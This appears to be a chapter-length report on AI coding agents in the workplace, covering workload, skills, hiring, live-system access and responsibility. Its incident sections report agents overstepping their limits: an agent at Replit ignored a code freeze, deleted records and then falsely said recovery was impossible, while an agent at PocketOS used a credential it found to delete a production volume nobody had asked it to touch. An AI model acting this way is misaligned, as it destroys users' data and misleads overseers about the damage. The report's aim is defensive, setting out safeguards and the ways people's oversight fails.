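Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley's Haas School of Business studied how AI changed whole working days. They published their first findings in the Harvard Business Review in February 2026. The study ran from April to December 2025 at a 200-employee US technology company, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Ye regularly observed people at work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews across departments. Employees had broad access to AI tools, but the company did not require them to use any.

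Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. In an interview with Laura Counts, Ye says that people took on work that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and so lost many of their natural breaks. Many also kept several tasks going at once. They felt energized while using the tools but busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ye warns that managers may come to expect the extra output, which pushes people to take on still more.

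The study follows one company and has no comparison group, so it can't establish how much of the extra work AI caused. But it helps explain why developers can report a lower workload and still have harder days. If an agent halves the effort each task takes and a developer takes on three times as many tasks, total effort rises by 50%.

Records of working time fit this account. Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering work, studied more than 500 developers. With AI, the developers merged 27.2% more pull requests but also made 19.6% more commits outside their usual hours, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Activity outside usual hours also rose at the company that doubled its output, but neither increase in such activity proves that AI made people work longer.

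Feeling productive is also weak evidence that the work is sustainable. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 84% of engineers said at two points in time that AI had made them more productive, while their experience of the work got worse.

The evidence on developers who are required to use AI is mostly testimony. *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, published by 404 Media in May 2026, includes anonymous accounts from people whose employers had told them to use AI. A designer at a midsized company said that staff had to use agents for broad changes to the code, and that nobody could judge whether so much code was well written or secure. Other developers said that correcting AI output often made their work slower and more frustrating. The article invites developers who feel pressured to get in touch, so such accounts show what a mandate can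 be like for an employee, but not how many feel that way.

### The productivity pressure paradox

A mandate can also make it harder to learn the tools. Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, call this the productivity pressure paradox. Managers expect AI to make developers faster, so they raise targets, which leaves the developers no time to learn the tools.

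Suppose Jonas works 40 hours a week. Learning to use agents well would take him four hours a week for two months, and they would then save him six hours a week. If his company raises his target by 10% on the first day of those two months, he needs 44 hours a week to meet it with his old methods, and 48 if he also learns to use agents. He puts off the learning, so he never saves the six hours a week.

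Miller and colleagues interviewed 54 developers at a large software company in 27 pairs. The developers in each pair shared a team, role and main programming language, but one used Copilot much more than the other. Over two months, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on 5.5. When Copilot failed, frequent users tended to divide the task into smaller parts or explain it differently, while infrequent users more often went back to working by hand. Many developers said that deadlines left them no time to experiment.

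Both members of each pair worked in the same team, so pressure alone can't explain why only one of them used the tool often. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone became more productive. Developers at the company that doubled its output also had a demanding target, but they had twelve months and unlimited tokens to reach it. A target probably does the most harm when it takes effect before people have had time to practice.

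Time set aside for learning helped the developers Miller and colleagues interviewed, and one part of the company provided three to five days of it per semester. Developers also valued watching a coworker use the tool on a task their own team often had to do, because general courses left them unsure where to start. Miller and colleagues suggest letting one or two experts in each team spend 10% of their time helping the others.

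### What developers learn and what they forget

People may learn less from a task when they complete it with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

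The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own.

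How people used the assistant also seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
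| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked about concepts may have been more curious. Still, asking questions took only a few minutes longer than handing all the work to the assistant. The experiment used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because agents leave less for the user to think about.

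A quiz right after a task measures what people failed to learn. The evidence that experienced developers forget skills they once had is much weaker. In *Software Engineers Say They're Losing the Ability to Code*, Vermes recounts how one engineer told 404 Media about forgetting how to build a routine part of a web application after years in the job. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records had more signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had qualified for major international competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to practice more rather than to avoid practice, but slow learners may also turn to AI more often.

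### Why it takes skill to check an agent

Requiring human review achieves little if reviewers can't recognize bad code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

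Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. Beginners succeeded 17% of the time, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. When participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a company can't rely on reviewers' confidence to tell whether a solution is correct.

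The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill, so it is better evidence that programming skill helps than of how much it helps. A visible failure also seemed to make people briefly more careful. They caught half of the hidden defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only one of the 11 that came after a correct task in between.

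Defenders of agent use reply that directing agents is a skill of its own. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports on a survey that asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building for agents and directing them. Developers also turned unwritten knowledge into written standards for agents. For example, a developer who writes down how vouchers and discounts combine may keep agents from repeating a mistake in later changes, which is more useful than catching it once in review.

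This skill is real, but it probably doesn't replace the older one. Mira has to understand the price rules to write them down, and she has to read an agent's code to notice when it breaks them. Choudhuri also concludes that developers must keep supplying judgment, because AI's skill is growing faster than its ability to judge its own work reliably. If AI reviewers become much better, people will need less programming skill for routine checks. Until then, a company that lets its developers stop practicing isn't maintaining skills it still relies on.

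### Fewer junior hires

It also matters whether companies still hire people who have not yet learned these skills. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub when GitHub launched Copilot for companies in January 2023. Comparing firms that bought Copilot with those that did not would not have isolated its effect, because the buyers had already been hiring more people. Technical hiring had also been falling since early 2022 for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

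They instead used a natural experiment, in which circumstances separate similar firms almost as random assignment would. Large firms review their GitHub contracts on dates set in advance. The lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve a new tool are already involved at that point, so buying Copilot then takes less effort. The firms had set these dates before Copilot for companies existed, so a firm with a February review was likely to get Copilot sooner than one with a November review, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

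A year after their review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. The reviews changed the decision of only about a fifth of the firms, so if they affected hiring only through Copilot, the effect on those firms must have been much larger. Dividing the change in hiring by the change in adoption gives the estimate:

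−0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41

The −0.079 is the 7.6% fall expressed as a natural logarithm. Since e^−0.41 is 0.66, Copilot reduced monthly hiring at these firms by about 34%. The same calculation with quarterly data gives a 29% reduction, but the data fit anything from 61% fewer hires to 9% more. The evidence that hiring fell is therefore stronger than the evidence on how far it fell.

Firms hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers, but hiring of experienced ones showed no clear change. The number of technical workers leaving, voluntarily or otherwise, did not rise. General budget cuts are an unlikely explanation, because hiring of accountants did not fall after the reviews, and reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring.

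The data end in June 2025 and cover a tool that suggested code and answered questions, so they don't show how agents affect hiring. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The results apply to large firms, and people those firms don't hire may find work elsewhere. According to Slashdot, James Bessen, a professor at Boston University, found that employment of software developers had reached a record 2.5 million after three years of AI use. Both findings can be true, since total employment can grow while first jobs at large companies become harder to get.

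Hiring fewer junior engineers saves an individual company money immediately, but Raymond and Dillon warn that it could eventually lead to a shortage of senior engineers, the people a company needs to judge what its agents produce.

### What a manager can watch

Work outside usual hours is the easiest warning sign to measure. A manager should compare each team's current level with its level before it used agents, counting only what people did themselves, such as writing reviews or sending prompts. If evening and weekend work stays higher for several months, the manager should ask the team why, and lower the output target if the target is the cause. Ye also recommends handling AI results that aren't urgent in batches, so that people can concentrate in between.

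Developers can easily lose the time they were promised for learning to use agents. If a policy allows four hours a week, the manager should check how many hours developers took in the weeks before a deadline. If a team never takes those hours, its target leaves no time for learning, even though the policy allows it.

Finished code is a poor guide to how well a junior developer understands it. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, Balepur and colleagues found that students with weak programming knowledge who used the agent submitted code about as accurate as stronger students' code, but understood it less well. The researchers tested understanding by asking students what a piece of their code was for and how the website would behave if it changed. A reviewer can ask similar questions before approving a junior's pull request. For the discount rule, the reviewer could ask what a customer with a €110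 basket and a €20 voucher pays, which lines determine that, and what would happen if the two steps were swapped.

A junior developer who can't answer questions about a change without an agent should work out the answers before the change is merged and write the next similar change by hand. The manager should keep the answers out of performance reviews, because juniors who worry about their ratings will prepare answers with an agent instead of admitting what they don't understand.

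## Giving agents access to live systems

A reviewer can refuse to merge an agent's code if it implements the discount rule incorrectly. An agent with access to the live system can bypass that review, because the system carries out commands as soon as it receives them.

Suppose the shop finds that the discount rule overcharged 300 customers and asks an agent to correct their orders. If the agent puts the correction in a pull request, Jonas may notice that it also changes orders that customers have already returned. If it runs the correction directly on the live database instead, he hears about the mistake from customers. He also needs a backup to find out the old prices if the command overwrote them.

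Companies often give developers more access than they need on a normal day so that someone can repair the database at night, and trust them not to use the extra access the rest of the time. An agent running under a developer's account has that access in every session, even though the developer may use it only twice a year.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was using Replit to build an application. The application's live database was deleted on July 18, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*.

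At the time, Replit applications used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr says it never thought the two would be the same. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles.

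The agent then wrote that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). But a user who believed the agent might have given up on recovering the data. After an incident, a company should get information about recovery from the provider's staff or documentation, not from the agent that caused the damage.

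Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" on July 20 and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began automatically separating test and live databases, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger fix. Replit says in its current documentation that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses another one.

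### Kiro, December 2025

The second case became public through a Financial Times report, *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), which cites four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers at AWS let Kiro change a system that shows customers what they spend on cloud services. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

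Amazon publicly attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson told TechRadar the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

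These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, since both describe an agent working with permissions that were too broad. Amazon doesn't deny that AI tools were involved but calls their involvement a coincidence. Its statement describes the interruption as brief but gives no other duration. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the lack of review by a second person mattered.

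Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at AWS. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, tells the story as the founder of PocketOS, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, tells it for Railway. Together they give this sequence:

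1. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task on staging when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. To fix the problem, the agent set out to delete a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do so, and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.
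4. The agent sent the deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. On Railway's website, a user could undo a deletion for 48 hours. Through the API, it took effect immediately and had no undo.
5. The volume held the live database. The backups attached to it disappeared as well, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

Crane's post, published on Saturday, April 25, places the deletion on "yesterday afternoon" and describes April 23 as the day before the incident, so it happened on Friday, April 24. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, dates it a day later.

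Reports also differ on how much data PocketOS lost, mostly because they describe different days. The company first restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payments, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes "significant data loss", which was accurate that weekend. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware reports only that the data was apparently restored in full.

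The lasting damage was therefore the disruption, mostly caused by not knowing that a usable copy existed. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Once the two were in direct contact, restoring the data took 30 minutes.

### Which safeguards would have stopped each incident

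The table applies five ordinary safeguards to these accounts. Its answers are judgments about what would probably have happened.

| Safeguard | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Only with a separate test database, because the agent had to write to the shared one | Yes, if the role had not allowed deleting the environment | Yes, if the token had worked only for web addresses |
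| Separate test and live systems | Yes | Probably not, because engineers had let the agent change the live system | Only if the agent could find no credential for the live system |
| Confirmation of destructive commands | Yes, if only a person could give it | Probably, if the engineer had read the request | Yes, if only a person could give it |
| Backups kept elsewhere | No, but they would limit the loss | No, and the main harm was the interruption | No, but a recent copy under PocketOS's control would have shortened the disruption |
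| A second person's approval | Probably, if the database had required it | Probably | Only if Railway had required it |

PocketOS had a staging system, but it did not protect the live system because the agent could reach a key to the live one. An agent effectively has the permissions of every credential it can find, whatever the company meant to give it. Before starting an agent, someone should search the machine and files it can access for keys and remove those the task doesn't need.

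Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the website didn't make the right choice obvious. These settings limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any that limit what it can do there. A token created to manage the live project's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete the project's data. A company should ask its provider about both kinds of limit.

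A confirmation has to come from a person through a channel the agent can't use. Crane's suggestions include typing the volume's name or approving the command by text message or email. Typing the name protects against a careless click, but an agent can type it too. Approval by text message is better, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages.

Railway chose a delay instead, and now holds all deletions for 48 hours. The delay helps even if nobody is paying attention when the command arrives, but someone has to notice the mistake within that time, as someone at PocketOS would have.

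SaaStr and PocketOS both recovered their databases from backups, although backups don't prevent any of the deletions in the table. Neither company knew at first that it had a usable copy. A company can avoid this uncertainty by restoring a backup to a test system every few months and recording how long it takes.

The shop could then extend its agents' access in steps. At first, an agent might only read error logs and a copy of the database without customers' names. Next, it could write commands for Mira to check and run. If those commands prove reliable, the agent could itself run the ones that are easy to undo, such as restarting a server. Deleting data and refunding customers should stay with people longest, because a good record with restarts is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a deletion.

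### Why written instructions are not a barrier

Both SaaStr and PocketOS had told their agents in writing what not to do. PocketOS had safety rules for its project, and Cursor's instructions prohibited irreversible commands in git, the program that records a repository's history, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover a command to a cloud provider.

A language model produces each action from all the text it has been given, including the instructions, the task, the files and any error messages. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely, but other text can outweigh it. If the agent's credential lacks permission for a command, however, the database refuses the command regardless of what the agent has read. SaaStr's code freeze existed only as text, so nothing blocked the agent's commands.

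An instruction can also fail when an agent misjudges the situation it applies to. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, a rule against deleting live data would not have stopped it. The agent's explanation is weak evidence, since a language model can write a plausible account of a mistake even if the account is wrong. The record of its commands is more reliable. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a similar later case from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5, a newer model, mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of that data.

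Better models and clearer instructions make such errors rarer, but agents take many actions. If good instructions reduce the chance of a destructive command to 1 in 100,000 actions, and the shop's agents take 2,000 actions a day, the shop should still expect a destructive command about every 50 days. The instructions are still worth writing because they reduce how often the other safeguards are needed.

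### Why people approve almost everything

Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. The person who answers is usually the one who started the agent and wants it to finish, so this is usually not a second person's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

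Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which has the best published figures, reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. They also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

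| Who checked the command | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89% |
| Either of the two | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's report that testers stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed. Adding a person to click through every prompt would therefore have improved the result by less than one percentage point. Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

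Anthropic sells Claude Code and was testing its own product. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a company's database may be more careful. But the difference would have to be very large to close the gap, and real users have shown that they find the prompts tiresome. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, points out that Cursor stops showing prompts for another company's tool once a user adds it to a list of allowed tools.

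People do object when a request gives them something to think about. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this difference must be that a plan contains more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests asking people less often and about larger decisions.

Suppose Mira's agents produce 200 permission prompts a week, three of which concern the live system. If an automated check handles the other 197, she can spend five minutes on each of the three. Anthropic also advises that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, so it doesn't replace narrow credentials.

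A company can check its own records to see whether approval has become routine. If most approvals arrive within two seconds of the prompt, developers are probably not reading the commands. The company can also repeat Anthropic's experiment by telling developers to expect tests, then occasionally showing them a harmless prompt that describes a dangerous command.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

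In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described another case, in which an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of a Swedish television show from a server it could access. The backup failed, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage. TV4, which had commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor". TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a smaller case, in which Claude Code allegedly erased a developer's files.

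The much larger outages of November 2026 have only an indirect reported link to AI. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine of them within six days, including failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) explains that IT teams were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had found, and that some of the repairs caused failures. Hochstein finds explicit reporting of such repair work only for the agency's outage. These cases are a reason to test urgent repairs, but they are not evidence about giving agents access to live systems.

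Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The failure rate can't be calculated from this count because nobody has published how many actions agents took on live systems. The rate would be one in 10,000 if they had taken 1.88 million actions, but one in 10 million if they had taken 1.88 billion. Cyera also sells security software, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

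Known cases are also a poor sample of all failures. Crane's post about PocketOS drew more than 6.8 million views, and a post by a founder who had deleted a database by hand would probably have drawn far fewer. But companies have little reason to publicize failures inside their own systems. The Kiro incident became public two months later, through unnamed sources.

People and ordinary software also break live systems, so even a reliable failure rate for agents would need to be compared with theirs. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage took many customers' websites and applications offline, with far worse effects than the Kiro incident. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI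 tools, but its public statement includes no counts to check this against.

The closest published comparison is between manual approval of agents' actions and an automated check. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen the mode themselves, and a language model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, the share among all sessions is unknown.

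A company can collect data on its live systems that outsiders can't. It should record every command that changes those systems, who or what issued it, and whether someone had to repair the result. It should also record blocked commands, because they show what an agent would have done with broader permissions. Any comparison between agents and people should cover the same kind of task, since people may handle the harder repairs.

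An agent that has restarted servers 3,000 times without an incident could still have a failure rate of almost one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in 3,000 restarts. That rate may be acceptable for restarting a server, which takes a minute to repeat, but it would be far too high for commands that can delete every customer's orders.

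## Deciding who answers for an agent's mistake

When an agent breaks something, people at the company will want to know whose fault it was. They may be asking what caused the failure, whose job it was to prevent it, who has to repair it, or who pays for it. Suppose Mira's agent refunds the wrong customers because a page in the shop's internal wiki is out of date. The page is part of the cause, and whoever maintains the wiki should have updated it. Mira may be the best person to correct the refunds, and the shop bears the loss. A manager who treats these four questions as one will probably blame Mira because she started the agent.

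### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. In one, on March 5, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Amazon blamed a "software code deployment", a description that leaves open whether a person or an AI tool had written the code.

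Amazon discussed the outages at its weekly retail technology meeting on March 10. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that the Financial Times had seen. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault did widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The later of the two versions the Financial Times saw no longer included the reference to AI.

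Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The note and the reply could both be accurate. The note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon counted incidents from about a week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, for instance when an engineer asks a tool which setting to use and types it in. The deletion is weak evidence either way, since Amazon may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding an embarrassing admission.

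Amazon's claim that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because without the tool's advice the engineer would presumably have done something else. But Amazon also says that its systems let one team's error have a broader impact than it should have, and that is probably the more useful thing to fix. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), a summary labeled as AI-generated, overstates AI's role. It attributes outages in both the store and AWS to AI-assisted changes, although Amazon says AWS was not involved.

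### The rule that Amazon says it never made

In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. It attributed this new rule, the most widely repeated detail, to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon also said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

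There is no good evidence that the rule ever took effect. Treadwell may have proposed it and then dropped it, or the newspaper may have misunderstood the plan. A company that cites Amazon as a precedent for senior approval is relying on a rule that Amazon denies having.

A different measure is better documented. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents about a temporary program for roughly 335 critical retail systems, such as those for ordering and payments. The program added "controlled friction" to software changes while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards. It applied to changes based on the damage they could do, whereas the reported rule would have applied based on the author's seniority and use of AI.

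A senior approval rule has some merit, because in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers were much better than beginners at finding hidden defects. But if two of the shop's ten developers are senior and the other eight open 80 AI-assisted pull requests a week, the two seniors can read only 18 of them, given eight hours each for review and 53 minutes per change. They would have to delay the other 62 or approve them unread, and approving them unread would put a senior engineer's name on the mistakes without preventing them. Juniors would also have a reason to hide their use of AI.

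### The case for holding the employee responsible

Amazon described both the wiki incident and the earlier Kiro incident as user error. The argument for holding an employee responsible for an agent's mistake has three premises:

1. The employee chose to use the agent.
2. The employee could check its work.
3. The employee could stop it.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes what happened when Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as a set of duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. Nobody had required him to let the agent carry out the changes from start to finish, and he later wrote that by doing so he had relied on it too much and removed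 safety checks.

An employee who is required to use AI has less choice. Amazon lets engineers report that AI doesn't help with their work, but Terkowitz also writes that those who don't take the time to learn "risk being left behind". An engineer under that pressure may still be free to do a particular task by hand. If so, the engineer is responsible for giving an agent an unsuitable task, but management is responsible for making it risky to refuse. If an output target can be met only with agents, the engineer has little choice even about which tasks to give them.

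Whether the employee could check the work depends on time, information and skill. The shop's developers open more changes than they have time to read. They could read any one of them, so after an incident someone can always say they should have read the one that failed. A fairer test is whether a careful person with the same workload would have read that change and noticed the problem. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they stopped reviewing code altogether. A manager who hears this needs to know whether people had time to review the code, because training or discipline won't help if they didn't.

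Gurtu (2026) argues in *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie* that real human oversight needs approval before consequential actions, records from which someone can reconstruct the agent's reasons, and a practical way to interrupt an action under way. Gurtu runs a company that sells AI agents, but the point about interruption is sound. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for a person watching the screen to react and press a stop button.

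An agent can also go wrong well before it does anything visible. Fortune reported in June 2026 on AWS research into agents that reason for a long time without checking the system they are working on. Their assumptions stop matching the system's actual state, and they then issue commands based on them. The person in charge may see nothing unusual until the command runs. The software around the model is then partly the cause, because it could have forced a check before the command.

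When a condition for holding the employee responsible isn't met, responsibility moves to whoever controlled that condition. That may be the manager who set the target, the team that configured the permissions or the company that built the tool. The employee can still be responsible for narrower failures, such as ignoring a visible warning or breaking company policy by switching off a safeguard.

*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) is harsher on Amazon. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, writes that Amazon cut staff, pushed the remaining teams to use AI, and then blamed people for not supervising it properly. Quinn thinks AWS usually handles its failures well but gets defensive when someone suggests that AI was involved. The argument is weaker on layoffs than on the push to use AI. Amazon cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025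 and January 2026, but Roytburg reports that the October cuts affected mostly middle managers, and the totals don't show that the teams behind these incidents had lost reviewers.

### What employers and tool makers reply

Employers can reply that someone has to own the result, whatever tool produced it. *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, states the company's traditional version of this principle as "you build it, you own it". If engineers could blame the agent, they would have less reason to check its work. Amazon's new guideline for software engineers similarly bases their evaluations on their effect on customers, the business and their teams rather than on their tools.

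This is a good reply to an employee who merges code carelessly. But the team in the post was small, chosen for particular skills, and free to decide how to deliver. Holding engineers responsible is easier to defend under those conditions than when management also dictates the tool and the volume. An employer that wants engineers to answer for the result should let them refuse an agent or delay a release.

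The principle also suggests that the person who ran the agent should help repair the damage. In practice, senior colleagues often repair it instead. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by Fastly, a cloud company, in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. If seniors quietly repair everything, the person who ran the agent learns nothing and the team's figures still look good. The shop could have that person work on the repair with a senior colleague and record the hours each spends.

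Tool makers can point out that users control how much freedom an agent gets. This is a fair reply when a user has switched off a warning that would have worked. It is weaker when the only safeguard was another permission prompt, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through. Tool makers also control the default settings, which many users will never change.

### Records that make an answer possible

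These arguments can't be settled unless the company's records distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) gives an example from a customer of HYPR, which sells identity software. An engineer was doing design work with an agent on a laptop that was already signed in to AWS. The agent needed details about the company's systems, so it used the engineer's credentials to get them. A log of such requests will show only the engineer's name unless something else marks the session as the agent's.

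Giving each agent its own identity solves part of this problem. An agent can then sign in under a name such as "refund agent" with only the permissions its work requires. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* describes a service in which agents can act on behalf of a user or as themselves. When an agent acts for a user, the log should record both names, so that a reviewer can tell who assigned the task and whether the user or the agent ran the command.

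Identity doesn't explain why an agent acted, so a company needs several kinds of record.

| Record | What it should contain | What stays unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent, and the person it acted for | Whether a person or an agent issued a command |
| Instructions and actions | The task, the model version, the pages and files the agent read, and each command with its result | Whether the error came from the task, the information or the agent |
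| Owner | A named person who can change the agent's permissions or switch it off | Who should have corrected a known weakness |
| Approval | The exact action approved, what the screen showed and how long it was open | Whether the approver could have seen the problem |

The log should keep a copy of each page as the agent read it. Otherwise, if someone corrects an outdated wiki page after an incident, reviewers will see only the corrected version. The agent must not be able to change or delete the log. Logged instructions and files can contain customer data or passwords, so the company should remove these from the log where it can and limit who may read the rest.

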